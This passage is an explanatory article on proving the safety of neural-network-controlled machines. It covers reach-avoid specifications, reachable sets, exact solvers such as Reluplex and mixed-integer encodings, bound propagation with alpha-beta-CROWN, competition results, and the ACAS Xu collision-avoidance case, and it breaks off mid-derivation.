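# Proving the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural-Network Controllers

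## What a safety proof for a network-controlled machine must show

A neural-network controller is a network trained to turn measurements of a machine's state into control commands, such as how hard a car should brake or how much torque a joint should apply. Engineers usually train one by reinforcement learning, where an algorithm adjusts the network to increase a numerical reward, or by having it imitate an existing controller. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists aerial navigation, autonomous vehicles and legged robots among their uses.

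Testing a network-controlled machine shows only what happened in the runs that someone tried. Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that no permitted starting condition leads the machine into a dangerous state. *Set Propagation Techniques for Reachability Analysis* (Althoff, Frehse and Girard, 2021) traces the idea to the early 1980s, when researchers began to prove properties of systems with discrete states automatically. Hardware makers adopted it widely, and in the 1990s researchers extended it to systems that move continuously, such as vehicles. Its use on machines controlled by neural networks came later. Since 2019, developers of verification tools have compared their tools on a shared set of such machines in a yearly competition. One of the competition's problems, a car that keeps its distance from the car ahead, is simple enough to write out in full.

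### The car and its loop

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe the car with six numbers: the position, velocity and acceleration of the lead car, and the same three for the car that follows. These six numbers are the state. The physical machine under control is the plant, and equations of motion describe it. Position changes at the rate of the velocity, velocity changes at the rate of the acceleration, and the acceleration *a* follows the commanded acceleration *c* with a short lag:

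a′ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²

The last term is air drag. The controller is a network with five layers of 20 neurons each. Its inputs are the set speed, the desired time gap to the lead car, the follower's own speed, the distance between the cars and the difference between their speeds. Its output is the follower's commanded acceleration. The network computes a new command every 0.1 seconds, the control period, and the car holds that command until the next one arrives.

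Each command changes the follower's speed, which changes the distance that the network receives a tenth of a second later. Controller and plant together therefore form a closed loop. In discrete time the whole loop fits on one line:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(x(t)))

Here x(t) is the state at step t, u is the network, and f is the plant, advanced by one control period. To get f from the continuous equations, the competition's organisers multiply each rate of change by the period and add the result to the current value. For the follower's acceleration this gives

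a(t+1) = a(t) + 0.1 · (−2a(t) + 2u(x(t)) − 0.0001v(t)²)

Five seconds of driving take 50 steps, so the state at the end depends on 50 nested uses of the same network. This nesting makes the problem different from verifying a network on its own, and *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* (Tran, Xiang and Johnson, 2020) treats the two as distinct lines of research. For instance, a proof that the network always commands braking when the gap is below 60 metres does not show that the braking comes early enough, because that also depends on the car.

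### The specification

A proof needs an exact statement of what "safe" means. Most work on these machines uses a reach-avoid specification, which has four ingredients: a set I of permitted starting states, a goal set G, an unsafe set A, and a time limit of T steps. The requirement is that for every starting state x(0) in I,

x(t) is in G for some t ≤ T, and x(t) is outside A for every t ≤ T.

The machine must reach its goal in time and never enter an unsafe state on the way. Akinwande and colleagues also let the set of unsafe states change from step to step, which a moving obstacle would require.

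In the car problem, the lead car suddenly brakes with a commanded acceleration of −2, and the follower must keep a safe distance for the next five seconds. The safe distance is 10 plus 1.4 times the follower's speed. The lead car starts at a position between 90 and 110 with a speed between 32 and 32.2. The follower starts at a position between 10 and 11 with a speed between 30 and 30.2. Both accelerations start at zero. If the lengths are metres, the starting gap is at least 79 metres and the safe distance is at most a little over 52. By the equations above, a follower that held its speed would lose about 12 metres of gap in the five seconds and, from the worst start, would still have about 15 metres to spare. A proof has to rule out the network commanding a hard acceleration from any start in these ranges.

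The car has no destination, so G is the set of all states and only the "avoid" half constrains the car. Another problem in the same competition uses both halves. A robot starts at rest near the point (3, 3) and must be within half a unit of (0, 0) in each direction after six seconds. A square obstacle with corners at (1, 1) and (2, 2) blocks the straight path.

Both specifications end at a time limit, so a proof for five seconds doesn't show that the machine is safe after that. Guarantees without a time limit usually need a certificate, which is a function whose properties imply safety for as long as the machine runs.

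### Why simulation cannot settle the question

Simulation cannot show that the car meets the specification from every possible start. The car's starting set is a box in four dimensions, one for each quantity that may vary. A grid with 100 values for each quantity needs 100 million runs, and those runs do not show what happens from the starts between the grid points. Althoff and colleagues make the same criticism of industrial practice in general. They say that simulation is good at exposing faults but gives no formal guarantee, because nobody can run all the scenarios.

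The one exception is when an engineer can bound how far apart two trajectories drift if they start close together. A single run then covers a small neighbourhood of starting states, and a finite number of neighbourhoods can cover the whole set. Such methods exist for plants and for networks. The proof relies on the drift bound, and the simulations only provide the trajectories around which it is applied.

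Showing that a machine is unsafe is much easier than proving it safe, because one unsafe run is enough. The competition includes a simple airplane model whose sideways position and three orientation angles must stay within fixed limits for two seconds. The airplane breaks these limits within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds, when every starting value is at the top of its permitted range. A numerical simulation is only approximate, so the developers of CORA, one of the competing tools, recompute that run with guaranteed error bounds before they declare the controller unsafe.

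### Reachable sets

A verifier covers all starts at once by tracking sets of states instead of single states. The reachable set at step t, R(t), contains every state the closed loop can be in at that step from any permitted start. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) defines these sets recursively, with R(0) as the starting set and R(t+1) as the set of states the loop can reach from R(t) in one step. If no R(t) overlaps the unsafe set, the machine stays safe from every permitted start.

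The exact reachable sets of a nonlinear loop are generally too hard to compute, so verifiers compute an over-approximation, a set that provably contains the true one and is usually larger. This is enough to prove safety because if the larger set contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set. For the "reach" half, verifiers usually check for one step at which the whole computed set lies inside the goal. This is stricter than the specification, which allows the system to reach the goal at different times from different starting states.

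A verifier's computed set can overlap the unsafe states even when the machine is safe. Suppose a machine's state is a single number x, its plant adds the command to x, and its network computes u(x) = −x/2. The loop halves x at every step, so from any start between −1 and 1 the state is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. Now suppose a verifier bounds the network's output separately, without tracking which command goes with which state. It adds the range of commands, −0.5 to 0.5, to the range of x and gets −1.5 to 1.5. The computed range grows by half at every step and reaches about −58 to 58 after ten steps. If the unsafe states begin at a distance of 2 from zero, the computed range overlaps them at the second step, although the real state always stays between −1 and 1. Working verifiers track many of these dependencies, but seldom all.

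### Soundness, completeness and the three verdicts

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the system is safe. A verifier that relies on over-approximation is sound by construction but, as the toy machine illustrates, incomplete. *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining the decisions of networks, uses "don't know" to describe the state in which the property holds but the bounds are too loose to prove it. Exact solvers, which encode the network without approximation, are complete for many questions about a network alone, but closed loops are harder to verify. Althoff and colleagues point out that for many kinds of system no algorithm can decide in a finite number of steps whether the system can reach a given state, although limiting the time horizon sometimes makes the problem decidable.

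A method can be sound in this sense while the program that implements it has bugs. A separate yearly competition, which covers networks without a plant, accounts for this risk in its scoring. It gives 10 points for a correct answer and none for "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong one (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). In the main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 problems, and the organisers counted one incorrect answer or missing counterexample against it. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, settled 2,637 and had 94 counted against it. A proof from one of these tools is strong evidence, though a careful engineer would want to confirm it with a second tool.

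A closed-loop verifier returns one of three verdicts. "Verified" means the computed sets satisfy the specification. "Falsified" means the verifier found a starting state from which the machine violates it. "Unknown" means the verifier could do neither, so the machine may still be safe. Four problems from the 2026 competition show all three verdicts, with the time each tool took; a dash means the tool's developers reported no result.

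| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following | verified, 3.2 s | verified, 2.9 s | verified, 0.1 s | verified, 0.5 s |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 s | falsified, 6.1 s | – | falsified, 1.9 s |
| Quadrotor | verified, 33 s | verified, 3,466 s | – | unknown, 9.5 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 s | – | – | unknown, 7.5 s |

### Unsafe, unproved and proved

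People often confuse three claims about a controller: that it is unsafe, that it is safe but a particular tool cannot prove it, and that it has been proved safe. The car's controller has been proved safe, while the airplane's is unsafe, meaning that at least one permitted starting state leads to a violation.

The quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, must climb to a set height and stay there. JuliaReach returned "unknown" although simulations looked fine, and it produced a proof only after its developers shrank each starting range from ±0.4 to ±0.004. CROWN-Reach proved the full problem by cutting the starting set into 1,024 pieces and checking them in parallel, which took almost an hour. We know that JuliaReach's "unknown" concerned a safe machine only because other tools proved it safe.

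Nobody has yet proved that the docking spacecraft is safe from every starting state. The craft must respect a speed limit that tightens as it approaches its target. Its simulations look stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA computes "explodes over time", and the problem has remained open for another year. The craft may be safe, or it may break the speed limit from a rare starting state that no simulation has tried.

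*Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) makes the same distinction between a controller that is unsafe and one that has not been proved safe. If the controller violates its specification, no sound verifier can prove that it complies. If it satisfies the specification, a proof may still be out of reach because a complete check may take too much computation and a fast one may be too loose. The distinction matters in practice because an unsafe controller needs changing, while an unproved one may only need a better tool, a longer run or a smaller starting set.

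Results also depend on the tool's configuration and on the exact control loop being analyzed. When Akinwande and colleagues ran six tools on a discrete-time version of the car, five proved it safe, in times from 0.5 to 111 seconds. The sixth, CROWN-Reach, which they had modified to work in discrete steps, was inconclusive, although it had verified the continuous version in three seconds. In the competition, three tools verified a pendulum's controller and immrax falsified it. Both results can be correct, because the immrax analysis assumes that the network updates its command continuously, whereas the others hold each command for 0.05 seconds.

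### Who trains and who proves

Usually, one group trains a controller to perform well and another then tries to verify it. *Verification in the Loop* (2021) calls this pattern "design-then-verify". The competition follows it too. The docking network was trained by reinforcement learning and the airplane's by imitating another controller, and the tool developers may adjust their tools but work with the networks as supplied. Tran, Xiang and Johnson observed in 2020 that every technique they surveyed started from an existing network. One reason, according to Chaudhury and colleagues, is that an exact check takes a lot of computation even once, and far too much to repeat throughout training. When a proof fails, the people who trained the controller have little to guide them in fixing it, because changes to the training settings often have unpredictable effects on the properties that the verifier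 checks.

Researchers disagree about where proof belongs in this process. Many still verify controllers after training and build stronger verifiers to do so, mostly by computing reachable sets forward in time, which *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) describes as the predominant approach. Others bring verification into training. Chaudhury and colleagues compute reachable sets at every training iteration, and *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (2024) describes a loop that adds points near a verifier's counterexamples to the training data until the verifier finds no more. *Scalable Synthesis of Verified Controllers in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) instead verifies a family of simple linear controllers, which then keeps the deployed network within the safety constraints.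 Others rely mainly on testing. In *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Corso, Moss and colleagues observe that autonomous systems are often too complex for formal verification, and they review methods that search simulations for failures and estimate how probable those failures are.

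## The case for verifying after training: proofs about the network alone

Verifying after training lets developers use any training method that makes a network perform well. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, call a network "verification-agnostic" if it was trained without regard to the verifier, and they give three reasons for wanting proofs about such networks. First, some training methods produce networks that are robust in tests but hard to verify, and developers should not have to give those methods up. Second, production training pipelines are often too specialised to modify. Third, a specification may itself contain a trained network, such as a generative model that simulates changes in lighting, and the verifier must handle that model however the network under test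 was trained.

The position also depends on verifiers getting better at checking the same networks, and there is good evidence that they do. Dathathri and colleagues took a network that classifies handwritten digits and tried to prove, image by image, that no small change to the pixels alters its answer. With the usual relaxation, based on linear programming, they proved this for 1% of the test images. With a tighter relaxation, which they reworked to run on graphics processors (GPUs), they proved it for 88% with the same network. On small colour photographs, the figure rose from 6% to 40%. The next year, *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reported higher percentages in about a thousandth of the time.

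These are all proofs about a network alone. The verifier receives a set of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and must show that every input in the set leads to an output that meets the condition. Researchers call this open-loop verification because no plant is attached. It is the best-developed part of the field, and many tools for whole control loops reuse its methods.

### A controller with two neurons

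Most of these methods were first developed for networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU takes a weighted sum z of the previous layer's values and outputs max(0, z), so it passes positive values on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Two of them are enough to build a small controller:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 0.5), for x between −1 and 1

Suppose x is the amount by which a vehicle exceeds its target speed and y is the braking command. When x is negative, both terms are zero and the controller doesn't brake. When x is between 0 and 0.5, the command equals x. Above 0.5, both terms grow at the same rate, so the command stays at 0.5, which engineers call saturation.

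The property to prove is that y never exceeds 0.5. This is clear from the formula here, but a verifier needs a procedure that also works for thousands of neurons. We name the two neurons p = ReLU(x) and q = ReLU(x − 0.5), so that y = p − q.

Each neuron is either on, passing its input through, or off, outputting zero. An activation pattern lists which neurons are on. Exact solvers use the fact that fixing this pattern reduces the whole network to a linear formula, which is easy to check.

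### How exact solvers work

A solver starts by bounding each neuron's input. The input of p lies between −1 and 1, and the input of q between −1.5 and 0.5. Both ranges include positive and negative values, so each neuron may be on or off and is called unstable. If the permitted inputs ran only from 0.6 to 1, both neurons would always be on. The solver could then replace p with x and q with x − 0.5, and the property would follow immediately. A neuron that is always on or always off over the input set is called stable and adds almost no work for the solver.

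Every unstable neuron doubles the number of patterns that may occur, so k unstable neurons allow up to 2^k patterns. The small controller has two unstable neurons and therefore up to four patterns:

| p | q | Inputs x | Formula for y | Largest y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | −1 to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 0 to 0.5 | x | 0.5 |
| on | on | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| off | on | none | – | – |

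No input produces the last pattern, since x would have to be both below 0 and above 0.5. Checking the other three proves the property. With 300 unstable neurons, a table like this could have about 10^90 rows, so practical solvers are designed to rule out large groups of patterns without listing each one.

One way is to hand the problem to a mixed-integer programming solver, a general tool for optimising linear formulas in which some variables must be whole numbers. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, give each unstable neuron an extra variable a, which is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. For a neuron with input z between l and u, and output r, the encoding is

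r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·a, r ≤ z − l·(1 − a), a = 0 or 1

If a is 0, the third condition gives r ≤ 0, which together with r ≥ 0 means r = 0. If a is 1, the fourth condition gives r ≤ z, which together with r ≥ z means r = z. In both cases, the remaining conditions exclude no legitimate value. The encoding is therefore exact, and the solver can look for the largest possible y.

The solver first lets each variable a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into an ordinary linear program. For the small controller, the linear program gives an upper bound of 0.75, which is too high to prove the property. The solver then sets p's variable to 0 in one copy of the problem and to 1 in another. The bounds become 0 and 0.5, which are low enough to prove the property without fixing q's variable.

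Verification time depends heavily on the limits l and u. Tjeng and colleagues first compute limits with a fast method, then spend more time on a neuron only if its sign is still undecided. They also give each neuron its own l and u. When they replaced these with one symmetric range per neuron, the average time per image for one digit classifier rose from 3.5 seconds to more than an hour.

The other family of exact solvers comes from satisfiability modulo theories, or SMT. An SMT solver combines a search over yes-or-no choices with a procedure that checks arithmetic. It looks for a violation, in this case an x between −1 and 1 for which y is greater than 0.5. It first assumes p is off, finds that y cannot then be positive, and closes that case. It then assumes p is on, splits on q, and finds a contradiction whether q is on or off. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property holds.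 If some case has a solution, that solution is an input for which the network violates the property.

### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

General SMT solvers handled networks badly because they had no built-in support for the ReLU and had to encode each one as an either-or statement. Before 2017, purpose-built tools could verify networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) verified networks with 300 neurons that engineers had built for a real aviation problem.

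ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about fitting it into certified avionics hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than three megabytes. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. Its five inputs are the distance to another aircraft, two angles and the speeds of both aircraft. Its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Earlier certification work had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters.

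Reluplex extends the simplex method, the standard procedure for solving systems of linear inequalities. Simplex starts from a trial value for every variable and repairs violated inequalities one at a time. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows their values to be inconsistent with the ReLU function. It repairs these inconsistencies in the same way, and splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repairing the same ReLU five times. After each split it recomputes the ranges of other neurons, which often turn out to be stable. Katz and colleagues observed that splitting on about 10% of the neurons often settled the rest.

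With a limit of four hours per question, Reluplex answered all eight easy questions about two of the networks, the slowest in 93 seconds. Of the four SMT solvers tested on the same questions, two answered none and the other two answered two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, answered three, each within a second, and timed out whenever it had to split cases.

The properties that mattered for safety took longer to prove. For 42 of the networks, Katz and colleagues proved, in about five minutes each, that the system never advises "clear of conflict" in a defined set of situations with another aircraft directly ahead. Proving a property about distant, slower aircraft took 2.7 hours per network on the 41 networks where the proof succeeded, and the tool ran out of time on the other four. One proof about a single network took 50 hours. After 11 hours, another search found an input on which a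 network's advice disagreed with the lookup table, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it.

Reluplex is vulnerable to rounding errors. It uses floating-point numbers because exact fractions would have made it far slower, and it periodically checks how much error has built up. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks raise confidence in the results but do not guarantee that they are sound.

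### Unstable neurons matter more than size

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, so every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Real networks are often much easier to verify than the worst case, and measurements by Tjeng and colleagues help explain why. They verified several digit classifiers against small changes to the image and recorded how many neurons were unstable for an average image.

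| Network | ReLUs | Possibly unstable | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, trained with a provable bound | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s |
| Small convolutional, trained with a provable bound | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, trained on adversarial examples | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s |
| Two hidden layers, trained on adversarial examples | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s |
| One hidden layer, trained with a provable bound | 500 | 298 | 312 s |

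The network that took longest to verify has 500 neurons, and a network almost a hundred times larger took about a seventh of the time. The number of unstable neurons predicts verification time better than the total number does, though not perfectly. Verification time also depends on how many wrong answers the solver can rule out beforehand, and it could rule out none for the 500-neuron network.

These results support verifying after training, since they show that an exact solver can verify a large network. But they also count against ignoring verification during training. The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, but the one trained to minimise a provable bound has fewer than a quarter as many unstable neurons as the one trained on adversarial examples (images altered to fool it), and the solver was almost 40 times faster on it.

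The time a proof takes also depends on the size of the input set. Katz and colleagues proved that one collision-avoidance network gives the same advice for all inputs within a given distance of one point. The proof took 6 seconds for a distance of 0.01, 22 minutes for 0.05, and about four hours for 0.1. This matters for controllers because they must behave properly over a wide range of states, whereas the image results cover only tiny neighbourhoods of single pictures.

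### Bound propagation

Bound propagation initially trades exactness for speed. The verifier computes guaranteed bounds on the values at each layer in turn, then checks whether the bounds on the network's output are tight enough to prove the required property.

Intervals are the simplest kind of limit. For the small controller, p lies between 0 and 1 and q lies between 0 and 0.5, so p − q is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This limit is sound, but it is twice the true maximum because the calculation combines p = 1, which happens only at x = 1, with q = 0, which happens only when x is at most 0.5.

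A better method keeps track of x by bounding each neuron between two straight lines instead of two numbers. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u, the lines are

α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere between 0 and 1

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope α from 0 to 1 keeps it on or below the graph. A stable neuron needs no approximation because its graph is already a straight line.

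The verifier now works backwards from the output. To get an upper bound on y = p − q, it replaces p with its upper line and q, which has a minus sign, with its lower line. The upper line for p is 0.5x + 0.5 and the lower line for q is α(x − 0.5). This gives

y ≤ 0.5x + 0.5 − α(x − 0.5) = (0.5 − α)x + 0.5 + 0.5α

The right-hand side is linear in x, so its largest value on the interval lies at one of the two ends. With α = 0 the bound is 1, no better than the intervals gave. With α = 1 it is 1.5, which is worse. With α = 0.5 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.75, the best for any slope. In a deeper network the verifier repeats the substitution layer by layer until only the network's inputs remain. It also needs l and u for every hidden neuron, which it can get by treating that neuron as the output and running the same procedure on the earlier layers.

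CROWN, an early method of this kind, chose α by a fixed rule. In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead improve the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts a network's weights. Every choice of slopes gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop at any time without risking a false proof. For fixed limits on the hidden neurons, the best slopes give the same bound as linear programming, and the mixed-integer solver did get 0.75 before it split anything. But optimised slopes can give a better bound than linear programming, because the verifier can also use them to tighten those limits, which the linear program normally takes as fixed.

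Bound propagation also covers more kinds of network than the exact encodings do. Mixed-integer encodings need functions made of straight pieces, whereas bound propagation needs only a lower and an upper linear bound for each operation. For example, on a stretch where a sine curve bends downwards, the line joining its ends lies below the curve and a tangent lies above it. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists bounds for multiplication, division, trigonometric functions and the softmax used in transformers, among others. A verifier that uses bound propagation can therefore accept almost any network, though for some networks the bounds will be too loose to prove anything.

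### Splitting what the bounds cannot settle

The bound of 0.75 doesn't prove that y stays at or below 0.5. Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into smaller ones and bounding each again. Suppose the verifier splits the small controller at x = 0, the point where p switches on.

- For x between −1 and 0, both neurons are off and y is exactly 0.
- For x between 0 and 1, p is on and equals x. Neuron q is still unstable, and with α = 1 its lower line is x − 0.5. The bound is y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5.

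The larger of the two results is 0.5, the true maximum, so a single split proves the property. The second half needed no further split even though q was still unstable there. In larger networks, skipping such splits can keep the number of sub-problems far below 2^k.

A verifier can split on inputs or on neurons. Controllers often have only a few inputs, in which case cutting the input set into smaller boxes works well. Li and colleagues describe a rule that cuts along the input with the greatest effect on the bound, estimated as the width of the input's range times the size of its coefficient in the linear bound. An image has thousands of inputs, so halving the range of one pixel achieves little. Verifiers therefore split image networks on neurons, creating one sub-problem where the chosen neuron is on and another where it is off.

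Neuron splits are harder to use deep inside a network than in the small controller. Neuron p takes x directly as input, so declaring it on shrinks the input range to x ≥ 0. Declaring a deeper neuron on imposes a condition on a complicated function of all the inputs. Basic bound propagation cannot use that condition, so its bounds can be very poor. The same problem arises in the small controller if the verifier declares p on but still lets x run from −1 to 1. Suppose the goal is to prove that the controller never commands less than zero. The upper line for q is 0.25x + 0.25, so y ≥ x − (0.25x + 0.25) = 0.75x − 0.25. At x = −1 this bound is −1, although x = −1 is impossible when p is on.

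Wang and colleagues solve this by attaching a multiplier β to each split. Since x is at least 0 in this sub-problem, subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the right-hand side, so the bound remains valid:

y ≥ 0.75x − 0.25 − βx

With β = 0.75 the terms in x cancel and the bound improves from −1 to −0.25. The verifier can also use the split to tighten the limits on q, whose input now lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The upper line for q becomes 0.5x, and with β = 0.5 the bound is 0, which is exact. In a real network the verifier adjusts the multipliers together with the slopes using the same gradient method.

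The multipliers also help with completeness. Xu and colleagues pointed out that branch and bound with plain bound propagation can fail to reach an answer even after splitting every neuron. One example is the pattern in which p is off and q is on, which no input can produce. The formula for y is then 0.5 − x, and a verifier that ignores the splits finds an upper bound of 1.5. With no neurons left to split, it can never discard the case. To solve this, they called a linear programming solver, which detects that the conditions contradict each other. With multipliers, the verifier often doesn't need the solver. Neuron q is on only if x − 0.5 is at least 0, so adding x − 0.5 to the upper bound keeps it valid. The result is (0.5 − x) + (x − 0.5) = 0, which is below 0.5, so the verifier can discard the case.

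### Why graphics processors changed the balance

α,β-CROWN combines these parts, and its name refers to the slopes and the multipliers. It runs in three stages. It first searches for a counterexample, starting from many inputs and moving each one in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation. If this search finds nothing, the tool computes bounds once for the whole input set. If those bounds are too loose, it starts branch and bound and continues until it has settled every sub-problem, found a counterexample or run out of time.

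The speed comes largely from the GPU, which is fast when it performs the same arithmetic on a lot of data at once. Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, and according to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as much computation as finding the gradient in a training step. The sub-problems all involve the same network and differ only in their limits and split conditions, so the tool can stack them and process tens of thousands together. Xu and colleagues also split several neurons at a time to produce enough sub-problems to use the GPU's full capacity.

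SMT and mixed-integer solvers are poorly suited to GPUs. They rely on the simplex algorithm, in which each step depends on the one before, and Katz and colleagues note that a large network can require millions of steps. Different sub-problems also need different sequences of steps, so a GPU cannot easily process them in parallel.

Xu and colleagues' verifier, running on a single GPU, was about 30 times faster than a basic branch-and-bound verifier that used linear programming. Wang and colleagues added the multipliers and reported speed-ups of up to a thousand times over verifiers of that type. Most developers have since turned to GPUs. Ladner and colleagues list 13 tools in the 2026 competition for network verifiers, and ten of the teams chose machines with a GPU. The newer tools still use older methods. α,β-CROWN uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks, and NeuralSAT combines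 bound propagation with the conflict-driven search of SMT solvers. Building a good verifier has also become easier. Vibecheck, which came second in the competition, was written in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code.

This progress supports the bet on better solvers, at least for networks on their own. There is weaker evidence that developers can train networks as they like and still expect a proof. Tjeng and colleagues compared fast bounding methods with exact answers on small digit classifiers whose training had not been tailored to those methods. The fast methods could guarantee robustness over less than half of the distance for which it actually held. Branch and bound can close such gaps, but the time this takes depends on the number of unstable neurons, which the training method strongly affects.

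### What a proof about the network leaves out

A proof of this kind covers one use of the network and leaves out the plant. Katz and colleagues proved that the collision-avoidance networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain dangerous positions, but left for future work whether an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision. Akinwande and colleagues write that verifiers for networks alone handle large networks, but verifiers for closed loops cannot yet handle the network sizes and nonlinear dynamics that autonomous machines require.

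For the small braking controller, the same proof holds in both a safe loop and an unsafe one. Suppose each command reduces the excess speed, so that the next value of x is x − y. If x starts between 0 and 1, it reaches 0 within two steps, and if it starts negative, it does not change, so x never leaves the range from −1 to 1. Now suppose an installer has reversed the sign of the command, so that the next value is x + y. From 0.6, x moves to 1.1, which is outside the range the proof covered, and then grows by 0.5 at every step, although no command ever exceeds 0.5.

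## The case for verifying after training: proofs about the whole control loop

The collision-avoidance networks show the same gap in a real design. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) took up the question that Katz and colleagues had left open, and found encounters in which an aircraft collides even though it follows the networks' advice.

Bak and Tran chose assumptions that favour the networks. The sensors are perfect, the aircraft carries out each advised turn exactly and immediately, both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies straight. A collision means that the two come within 500 feet of each other horizontally at the same altitude. This test is easier than real flight, where intruders turn and pilots react late, so a safe design should at least pass it. The earlier proofs are still valid,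 but the system issues new advice every second, and whether the aircraft collide depends on the whole sequence of advice.

Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, had already analysed a narrower version of the problem. They fixed the two speeds at 700 and 600 feet per second and put both aircraft at the same altitude, where only five of the 45 networks are in use. In about 12 days of computing, they proved that 90.3% of the possible starting positions and headings do not lead to a collision. The remaining 9.7% may be safe or unsafe, because they did not search those cases for collisions. Their result is compatible with Bak and Tran's, which let the aircraft's own speed range from 100 to 1,200 feet per second. With tighter limits on that speed, Bak and Tran also proved the system safe, though for a version that rounds its measurements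 before passing them to the network.

Both teams worked with networks that other people had trained, and between them they found a large safe region and a real flaw. Verifying after training is meant to produce results like these. But proving things about the whole loop, called end-to-end verification, becomes much harder the longer the loop runs.

### One control period at a time

The most common approach is forward reachability, and the method of Clavière and colleagues is a simple example. The verifier starts with a box, meaning one range for each state variable, and repeats three steps for every control period.

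1. Enclose the network's outputs. The verifier propagates the box through the network to find every piece of advice that the network might give for a state in the box.
2. Enclose the plant's motion. It solves the equations of motion with guaranteed error bounds. This produces one box that contains every state during the period and a smaller box that contains every state at the end of it.
3. Check and continue. It checks the first box for unsafe states and starts the next period from the second, once for each piece of advice that may apply.

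The first box matters because a collision can happen between two pieces of advice. Bak and Tran check for collisions only once a second, which is enough to show that a system is unsafe but not to prove that it is safe.

With five possible advisories per second, 20 seconds of flight could produce 5^20 boxes, or about 10^14. Clavière and colleagues therefore keep at most five boxes at a time. When there are more, they merge the two closest boxes with the same advisory into one box that contains both. The result is still sound, but the merged box usually contains states the aircraft cannot reach.

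They also had to divide the starting set. An encounter starts when the intruder crosses a circle with a radius of 8,000 feet around the aircraft. A single box around that circle would include its centre, where the two collide, so they split the circle and the possible headings into 198,764 small boxes and analysed each separately. Whenever a proof failed, they split the box into eight smaller ones and tried again, up to twice. The proofs covered around 75% of starting conditions for intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right, and between 85% and 100% elsewhere. Clavière and colleagues suggest using a map of the proved region in flight, with the aircraft switching to a more robust controller whenever an encounter starts outside it.

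### How a safe loop becomes unprovable

The saturating brake controller from the previous section, which commands u(x) = x for small excess speeds and 0 for negative ones, shows where the extra states come from. In its safe loop, each command reduces the excess speed:

x(t+1) = x(t) − u(x(t))

Suppose x starts between 0 and 0.4. The command then equals x, so the true state is 0 after one step and stays there. A verifier that uses boxes first finds the range of x, then the range of u, and subtracts one range from the other:

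| Step | True state | Computed range of x | Range of u over it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.4 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.8 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.2 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.4 |

As in the earlier example of a loop that halves its state, the subtraction ignores which command goes with which state, so the lower end of the range falls by 0.4 at every step. If the unsafe states begin at −1, the proof fails at the third step.

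A better verifier for the network alone would not help, since every range of u in the table is already exact for the range of x beside it. Cutting the starting set into four pieces of width 0.1 does help, narrowing the computed range after three steps to −0.3 to 0.1. But a machine with four state variables would need 4^4 = 256 pieces for the same improvement, and one with twelve would need almost 17 million.

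The better remedy is to keep the link between x and u, which bound propagation can do by expressing both in terms of the starting state. For x between 0 and 0.4, neuron p is always on and q is always off, so u = x and x − u is exactly 0. Researchers call these bounds symbolic because they contain the variable itself and not only its range.

Symbolic bounds can also work well when a neuron is unstable. Suppose x starts between −0.2 and 0.4, so that p may be on or off. The upper line for p is (2/3)x + 2/15, and with slope α = 1 the lower line is x. Subtracting each line from x gives

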